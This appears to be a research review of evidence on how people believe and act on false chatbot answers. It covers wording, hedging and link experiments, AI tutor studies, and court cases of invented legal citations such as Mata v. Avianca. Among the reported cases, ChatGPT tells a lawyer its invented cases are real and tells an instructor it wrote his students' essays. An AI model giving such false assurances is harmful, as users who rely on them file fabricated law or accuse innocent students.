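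This experiment goes a step further than the tests of legal tools by Magesh and colleagues, because it counted invented material only if a student failed to remove it. Students missed some of the material that o1-preview invented. A practicing lawyer with a client and a reputation to protect might check more carefully, or less carefully under time pressure. The trial also had no judge or opposing lawyer to catch an error, so it couldn't measure the loss that would follow. The harm from filing one invented case could outweigh the hours a lawyer saves on every letter.

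### Willingness to act on legal advice

People without a lawyer are less likely than law students to spot a legal error. "Objection Overruled!" (2025), by Eike Schneiders and colleagues, reports three experiments, with 288 participants in total, on how such people respond to legal advice. Participants read advice written by lawyers and advice written by a language model, and rated how willing they would be to act on it.

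When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were significantly more willing to act on the language model's. A second experiment produced the same result. In the third, participants tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart and did better than chance. So the preference doesn't seem to depend on people being unable to tell them apart.

These experiments measure people's willingness to act on a language model's advice in general, not on false advice specifically. They suggest that a model's writing style gives people little reason to hesitate, which would make a false answer more dangerous. But following the model would be sensible if its advice were better than the lawyer's.

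In health experiments, by contrast, people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research. The review also notes that this evidence is based largely on what people intend to do, not on what they do. The legal experiments have the same limitation. Participants said whether they would follow advice about an imaginary dispute, without having to give up a claim or pay a court fee as they might in a real one.

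## Experiments on expressed confidence, warnings and cited sources

To test whether confident presentation itself makes people believe false answers, researchers keep the answer the same and change its wording, its length or what appears beside it. These experiments show that presentation affects belief, but the size of the effect varies widely.

### What readers can tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave its answers. Readers saw only the question and the model's written explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each of the 301 readers judged 40 answers that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o had given to exam or trivia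 questions.

The researchers measured calibration by sorting the answers into bands of similar confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each band:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |conf − acc|

- ECE is the expected calibration error, added up over all the bands.
- n is the number of answers in a band, and N is the number of answers overall.
- conf is the average confidence in the band, and acc is the share of its answers that were right.

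If readers were 90 percent sure of each of 100 answers and 55 were right, their calibration error would be 35 percentage points. Readers' calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the answers' accuracy.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overrate these answers however they were worded.

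The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, while readers' confidence was higher for it only 59 or 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The explanations conveyed to readers very little of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt.

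Steyvers and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers' confidence in the answers rose at each step, which is direct evidence that confident wording increases belief. Length had a similar effect. GPT-3.5's explanations typically ran to 115 words in the long version, 34 in the short version and nine in the version with no reasons. Readers trusted the long version most, but they could tell right answers from wrong ones no better with it than with the version that gave no reasons.

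The researchers also simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their answers to the exam questions did not. Few of them knew the subjects well enough to find a better answer when the model's was doubtful, so readers mostly chose whatever the model had chosen.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* that laypeople rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were about as inclined to follow them. The questions and the doctors' answers came from HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Four physicians graded the AI answers. In one experiment, about 100 participants tried to tell which answers came from a doctor and were right about half the time, no better than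 chance.

A "low-accuracy" answer was not necessarily false, however. Physicians rated whether each answer was accurate as yes, maybe or no, and an answer with three maybes and a yes counted as low accuracy. The doctors' answers were also a weak standard for comparison because some were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found the AI answers easier to understand. The study shows that laypeople can't reliably detect answers that physicians doubt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

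### Hesitant wording

The largest effects of wording come from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). In a simulated trivia task, people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent with the plain phrase "I would answer it's", and 92 percent with "I'm completely sure it's". But these were templates rather than real chatbot answers, so participants had little else to base their decisions on.

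*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on more realistic answers. The study asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

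| Group | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with an impersonal hedge | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with a personal hedge | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

The personal hedge significantly improved accuracy, but the impersonal one did not. The answers were collected in July 2023, and the AI system was wrong far more often than a current one would be on most questions, so the result does not show that people generally do better without AI.

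The experiment is more useful for measuring the effect of false answers. On the four questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were wrong 67 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people without AI. People without AI nearly always searched the internet, while most of those with AI answers did not. The false answers therefore did harm partly by replacing searches that would often have found the right answer.

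*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that found a much smaller effect. The researchers showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions of these answers were wrong. The false medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the usual dose. Some participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

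On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated right answers about 0.15 points above wrong ones, so the confidence label and the truth of the answer had similarly small effects on their judgment. When participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust in the chatbot fell further on average if it had shown high confidence. Outside an experiment, people often never learn the right answer, so confident errors may reduce their trust in a chatbot only slightly.

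The effect may be small partly because people interpret confidence labels differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users before the experiment. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. For a user like her, the label could increase overreliance.

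### Explanations, links and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested these features separately. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and showed them answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open any links Theta gave but had to agree not to search the web.

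| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw no explanation or links, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Agreement with ordinary errors is probably lower, so the comparisons between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

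But most chatbots and AI search tools give an explanation along with any links. When people saw both, they accepted 76.9 percent of wrong answers, almost the same as when they saw only a yes or no. Adding links to an explained answer still helps a little.

The links were also better than many that people encounter. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. In Oumi's February 2026 test, by contrast, the linked pages failed to fully support more than half of the correct AI Overviews. Still, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time and gave Theta's wrong answer the other 63 percent. Those who had links but didn't open them answered correctly 24 percent of the time. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, so reading the source may not explain the whole difference.

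People also seem to overstate how much they check. In the 2024 hedging experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and asked participants what they had based their answers on. Participants opened a link in about a third of cases, but in about two-thirds they said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. This gap is a reason to be cautious about the survey by Warren and colleagues, in which about 95 percent of 1,000 US chatbot users said they verified answers at least some of the time.

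Participants were also less likely to agree with answers that visibly contradicted themselves. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations did so. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3 percent of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so other features of those questions could explain part of the difference.

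### Faster searches and marked errors

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, compared an ordinary search engine with an AI search tool that was built on GPT-3.5 and gave direct answers without links. They asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and each make five choices between pairs of cars, looking for the most cargo space relative to length.

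People using the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine. On the first four choices, both groups were right more than 90 percent of the time. For the last choice, the researchers included a car whose cargo space the AI tool often got wrong because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats down. The search group was still right 93 percent of the time, but the AI group's accuracy fell to 47 percent.

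In the AI group, the tool gave 27 of the 51 members a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them asked again about the figures. The other 24 received accurate information and chose correctly. Many of them had asked several simpler questions or reworded the question instead of copying it from the instructions.

The share of false answers believed, b in the harm formula, was 100 percent. That figure comes from a single question, on which the tool gave a plausible number that participants had no reason to suspect. They were also choosing a car for an imaginary business, and were paid $4 whether or not they chose correctly. But the AI group rated its tool as reliable as the search group rated the search engine, and enjoyed using it much more, so the error did not put them off the tool.

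In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool to make similar choices. For some of them, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50 percent or less. On the choice designed to mislead them, 26 percent of people without highlighting were right, compared with 53 percent of those who saw doubtful measurements in red. When the tool also highlighted confident measurements in green, 58 percent were right. The highlighting worked mainly because people asked again when they saw a measurement in red.

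The design favored the highlighting, though, because Spatharioti and colleagues supplied the model with the correct measurements for every search except the first one in the final task. The red marks therefore tended to appear on real errors, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake or highlight the wrong number. The experiment is good evidence that people will respond to a specific, well-placed warning, but such warnings would probably help less in an ordinary product.

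### Disclaimers

A disclaimer warns about a whole type of answer, for example by saying that a chatbot is not a doctor. Such warnings have almost disappeared from medical answers. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), 26.3 percent of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but 0.97 percent did in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025.

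Where a warning remains, people may not see it. The Guardian found that Google's warning on AI health summaries is easy to miss.

The decline in disclaimers would matter most if disclaimers changed what people do. The experiment by Warren and colleagues offers limited evidence on whether they do. Its medical answers, including the one with the dangerous labetalol dose, ended by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional. Participants rated these answers slightly less accurate than the others, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with about 3.7. The closing advice may have lowered the ratings, or people may be warier about medicine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no group saw the medical answers without the advice. Either way, the advice didn't make people reject the answers.

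A standard disclaimer would probably influence users less than a hedge about a particular answer. In the 2024 hedging experiment, most participants thought the AI hedged because it had trouble with that question, which gave them a reason to check. A few thought it was avoiding liability or had been programmed not to give medical advice. Users are more likely to interpret a disclaimer in one of these last two ways if it appears on every medical answer. Companies may still want disclaimers as a legal defense, whether or not they influence users.

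*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* recommends disclaimers on all medical answers, adapted to the severity of the case and the type of question. Adapting them is the more promising part, because a warning that appears only when someone describes chest pain gives that person information about their own situation.

### The cost of hedging

Hedging can also make people doubt correct answers. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 false. People believe 80 percent of its plain answers and 60 percent of those that begin with "I'm not sure, but", whether or not the answers are true.

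People believe 72 right answers and 8 false ones if the chatbot never hedges, and 54 right answers and 6 false ones if it hedges every answer. Hedging every answer therefore prevents 2 false beliefs but also 18 true ones.

Suppose the chatbot hedges only the 20 answers it is least sure of, and 5 of these are false. That split is realistic for a model whose confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The hedging is calibrated, since 75 percent of the hedged answers are right, compared with 94 percent of the others. People believe 9 of the 15 right answers that are hedged and 60 of the 75 that are not, or 69 in total. They believe 3 of the 5 false answers that are hedged and 4 of the 5 that are not, or 7 in total.

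| Hedging | Right answers believed (of 90) | False answers believed (of 10) | True beliefs lost per false belief prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 8 | – |
| All 100 answers | 54 | 6 | 9 |
| The 20 least certain answers | 69 | 7 | 3 |
| Only the 10 false answers | 72 | 6 | 0 |

In this example, calibrated hedging prevents fewer false beliefs than uniform hedging, but it loses only a third as many true beliefs for each false one prevented. Uniform hedging would be worthwhile only if a false belief did more than nine times as much harm as a true belief did good. That may be true for the dose of a dangerous drug, but it is very unlikely for film trivia.

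The example leaves out what people do once they are in doubt. If they look up the answer, a hedge on a right answer costs them only a few minutes, and a hedge on a false one may lead them to the truth. The hedges in the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues appeared at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They still helped more on wrong answers than they hurt on right ones:

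| Participants who answered correctly | Plain AI answer | Hedged AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal hedge, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| Personal hedge, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedge, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal hedge, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

This analysis was exploratory, and the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even if the differences are real, the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. The personal hedge improved overall accuracy when half of the answers were wrong. If only 10 of 100 answers were wrong, the same percentages would mean about three fewer correct conclusions on the 90 right answers and only one more on the 10 false ones. Roughly calculated, a personal hedge on every answer would reduce overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. As chatbots become more accurate, hedging every answer becomes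 harder to justify, and hedges need to be more closely matched to the answers that are wrong.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a primary target when they train and evaluate models. Benchmark scoring usually works against this by rewarding guessing, and users' preferences may work against it too. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw personal hedges rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. Microsoft, whose researchers helped run the experiment, now includes examples of such hedges in its design guidance. But it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with their own users.

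## Studies of learners and teachers

Learners have trouble spotting a false answer because doing so often takes the knowledge they are trying to acquire. One mistake can also lead to others, since later lessons may build on it. But many students have a textbook and a teacher who may correct them.

### A mathematics experiment in Turkey

The best-known evidence that AI can harm learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The experiment involved nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

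The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice:

- Control classes had their notes and textbook.
- "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.
- "GPT Tutor" classes had the same chat window, but the researchers gave the model the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints instead of answers.

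Adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages gives these scores out of 100:

| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, a loss of about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no measurable difference to exam scores. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, though they hadn't.

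### Why the exam scores fell

For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer 51 percent of the time, made reasoning errors 42 percent of the time and made arithmetic errors 8 percent of the time.

Comparing the two tutors can't show whether these false answers caused the exam loss. GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, did no harm, but it also didn't give students the answers, so either difference could explain the result.

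Bastani and colleagues compared results on individual problems to test whether GPT Base had taught students wrong methods. If it had, students should have lost the most on exam problems that matched the practice problems it got wrong. Its reasoning errors sharply lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that these errors carried over to the exam. Arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as reasoning errors, although students following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer. The researchers conclude that students copied the answers and used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students who copied without reading the working would not have learned its methods, including the wrong ones.

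Copying is probably the main cause of the exam loss, but false answers may also contribute. The point estimates imply a loss of 3.5 points even on problems that GPT Base always got right. At the observed rates, reasoning errors add about 1.2 points and arithmetic errors add 0.8, so false answers would account for a little over a third of the total loss. However, none of the three estimates differs from zero at the 5 percent significance level, so the true share could be nothing or more than half.

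Current models would get far more of these problems right than GPT-4 did. That should remove most of the loss from false answers, but it wouldn't stop students from copying and may even tempt them to copy more.

### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

Researchers can isolate the effect of false answers by inserting them deliberately. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors in the material. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. They could also report problems using a button on each answer, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage this.

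Learners had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right on average, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60 to 66 percent right on the same problems.

The reporting rate may understate how many learners had doubts, since some may have been suspicious without pressing the button. But the drop in accuracy shows that few of them reached the right answer. Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap. The gap was also measured on problems that people worked on with the chatbot at hand, so it provides little evidence of how long the false beliefs lasted.

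The participants' reasons for not checking answers fit Levine's truth-default theory. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which does not help beginners. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People who trusted it less correctly reported more errors. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, while accuracy fell more among women and people who knew less about statistics. Tiffany Li suggests in Stevens News that teachers might delay the use of such chatbots until students have learned the basics.

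In a second study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined changes to the chatbot's usual confident and eloquent style. Learners adopted wrong answers less often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, which fits the experiments with adults on hedging.

Children may not mean the same thing as adults when they call a chatbot trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 students aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some of the younger students deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers, but called them trustworthy because they did what they were built to do. Students aged 10 to 13 also set their chatbots to sound more confident than students aged 14 to 18 did. Age may not explain this difference, because the groups were small (24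 younger and 15 older students) and attended different workshops. The paper also cites earlier research in which school-age children were more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults were.

### How often AI tutors are wrong

The planted errors show what happens when a tutor is wrong, but not how often that happens. Tutors can be wrong in more ways than search engines can, because they also judge the student's work. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had configured, distinguishes missed errors from false errors. A chatbot that praises a student for writing that 7 × 8 = 54 has missed an error, which leaves the false belief in place. One that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer has reported a false error, which may persuade the student to give up a correct belief.

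Google's Gemini missed most of the mistakes that children made in a recent classroom study, *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026). The children shared their screens with Gemini and talked to it while solving tasks in Scratch, a programming language in which users snap together colored blocks. The researchers coded 1,170 cases from the classroom:

| What Gemini did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified a mistake | 151 |
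| Hinted vaguely at a mistake | 33 |
| Missed a mistake | 371 |
| Diagnosed a mistake that didn't exist | 48 |
| No mistake was present or under discussion | 567 |

Gemini missed a real mistake in 67 percent of the 555 cases where it could have caught one. In a smaller pilot, it had missed only 8 of 45, or 18 percent, so a school relying on the pilot would have expected a much better tutor. In the example the researchers give, Gemini assured a child that the blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. A missed mistake doesn't always involve a false answer, though, because a tutor can also miss one by talking about something else.

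Another of Google's tutoring systems, LearnLM, appears far more reliable in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms. Human tutors checked the messages that LearnLM drafted for students and flagged factual errors in five of 3,617, or 0.1 percent. In one, LearnLM asked a student to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3 before sending the message.

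These rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. LearnLM exchanged written messages about mathematics, while Gemini had to follow a child's work on a screen. The UK researchers counted LearnLM's false statements, which will be few if a tutor mostly asks questions, but not the student mistakes it overlooked. The audit also relied on busy human tutors to notice the errors, and Google helped run the trial. The 0.1 percent figure is good evidence that a supervised AI tutor can avoid stating falsehoods, but it doesn't show that LearnLM understood what each student had got wrong.

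A model can give incorrect feedback even when it has the right answers. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) evaluated GPT-4's comments on students' answers to a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. GPT-4 used solutions supplied by the instructors, but about 7 percent of its 2,389 comments contained errors, ranging from small technical slips to misleading explanations of a concept. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer errors.

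A right answer can also hide a misunderstanding. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes correctly gets 1/4, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested whether two AI models could spot such flawed reasoning in real answers from the mathematics platform Eedi. The more capable model did better but still missed some cases. The best-performing model raised roughly four false alarms for every real problem it caught, so most of the students a teacher followed up with would not need help.

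Human tutors make mistakes too. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students complained about tutors who marked a right answer wrong, misunderstood a question or set a problem that was too easy. They reported five such mistakes in the human tutoring condition and five in the AI condition. These numbers are small and include only mistakes that students noticed. Noticing a mistake lowered a student's opinion of the tutor, but students usually explained the mistake away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it.

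### Trials of whole tutoring programs

Several trials published in 2026 measured what students learned from AI tutors in real courses. Their results reflect the whole effect of having a tutor, including extra practice, better explanations, copying and any false answers, without isolating the effect of the false answers.

| Students and tutor | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, teacher-led lessons with Gemini | +0.26 |
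| Tennessee, Khan Academy with an AI tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| 19 universities, AI designed by course instructors | +0.32 |

In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Gemini's tutoring feature in some lessons for eight weeks. The gain was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Teachers planned the lessons and led a discussion afterward, which gave them a chance to catch errors. Only 2.1 percent of Gemini's messages contained a direct solution, so students also had less to copy than those in Turkey.

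Stronger students gained most. The researchers estimate that a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Weaker students may have been misled more often, or they may have struggled to read the replies. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation and weak reading or computer skills were the main barriers. They couldn't confirm the cause because students shared devices, which prevented them from linking conversations to individual test scores.

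In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years and found gains similar to those from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Students messaged the AI tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, so it had little opportunity to mislead them.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reported that university students also gained, by 0.32 standard deviations on assessments they typically took in person with pen and paper. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59, and doesn't show whether false answers held any students back.

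Some studies have compared AI help with human help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, hints written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for no help. Gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from those with ChatGPT's hints. *StudentBench* (2026) found AI and human tutoring equivalent for the GRE, an exam for admission to US graduate schools. "Equivalent" here means within 0.25 standard deviations, so the two could still differ by nearly as much as the whole gain in Sierra Leone.

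An average gain can also hide harm from false answers. Suppose a tutor explains 2 percent of topics wrongly, and each wrong explanation lowers a student's score on that topic by about 35 percentage points, as in the statistics experiment. The average score would fall by 0.7 points out of 100, or about 0.025 standard deviations on the Turkish exam. The Sierra Leone estimate has a margin of error of 0.23 in either direction, so a trial of that size could not detect such a loss. The loss would be small for the average student, but a student who needed one of the wrongly explained topics for the next course might still notice it.

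### Teachers and institutions misled

False answers that chatbots give teachers may harm their students. In May 2023, Rolling Stone and the Washington Post reported that an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce had pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT answered that it had, and he told the students they would receive an incomplete grade, just as many of them were graduating. The university later said that nobody had failed the class or been kept from graduating because of the accusation. At least one student cleared their name using time stamps in Google Docs.

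ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other people, so it could not determine whether it had written the students' essays. The instructor made the same mistake as the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real. The instructor could have tested the method on a few essays written before ChatGPT existed. If ChatGPT had claimed to have written even one of them, he would have known the method was unreliable. Instead, the students had to prove their innocence, even though it was the instructor who had relied on ChatGPT.

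In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord, a 418-page, ten-year plan to modernize its education system. CBC News found that at least 15 of the plan's citations were to works that don't exist. One was for *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly a 2008 film from the National Film Board of Canada. The same citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film.

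Fabricated citations are typical of language models, and a model could have learned this one from the style guide. But a person could also have copied it, so the citation alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible. It also doesn't show that any of the plan's recommendations were wrong. To find out, someone would have to trace each fabricated citation to the claim it was meant to support and look for real evidence.

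## Court records of invented citations

A court decision about an invented citation usually records who relied on it, what they filed and what happened to them. Medicine and education have no comparable public record. Court records are therefore the best available evidence that people believe false answers and act on them, but they include only errors that someone caught and a judge wrote about.

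### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

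The lawyer who researched this argument, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". The judge, P. Kevin Castel, reconstructed the exchange from the chat history in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it replied that it did, without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific federal holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them. In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was right.

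Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited. Two weeks after he filed it, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had searched for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

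Those excerpts should have ended any doubt that the cases were invented. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese about losing his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether its other cases were fake. It answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Schwartz first told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. He later said that he had already suspected *Varghese* was fake, and that this answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. Even with the full chat history, it is unclear when Schwartz stopped believing the chatbot.

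Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to write to Mata and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion. He made clear that he would have seen the matter differently if they had admitted the error when Avianca first questioned the cases.

### How many cases courts have recorded

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that publicity about the case would protect other lawyers from the same mistake. By May 2025 he thought that hope had been naive (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*). He was writing about a database of such cases that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin had started that April.

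To enter the database, a decision must do more than mention AI use in passing, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. This material is usually a fabricated citation, but it can also be a false quotation or a misdescribed case. *AI Hallucination Cases* also includes, at Charlotin's discretion, some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry doesn't necessarily mean that the court punished anyone.

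| Date | Cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| January 2026 | 912 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October cases, or 68 percent. Charlotin has better access to court information there than in most countries. Other counts are similar. In early June 2026, when he had 1,058 US cases, Lexis had attached a warning about suspect citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library.

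US decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 10 October. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted these entries in a downloaded copy of the database. The increase up to 2025 may be exaggerated, because Charlotin had to find older cases retrospectively. But the 2026 total was already 74 percent higher than the total for all of 2025.

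Within 2026, however, the numbers seem to be falling. The database has 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools.

Some of this decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. He added 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but the database had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must have been earlier decisions. The third-quarter figure has had less time to grow than the first-quarter one.

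Other errors may also be replacing invented cases. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to catch than invented cases. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware business dispute, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief that contained fabricated quotations, and filed a corrected version the day after the other side complained. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

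### Who gets caught

People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases in the October data, or 59 percent, and lawyers for 587. The other 20 or so entries involve expert witnesses, prosecutors, judges and others.

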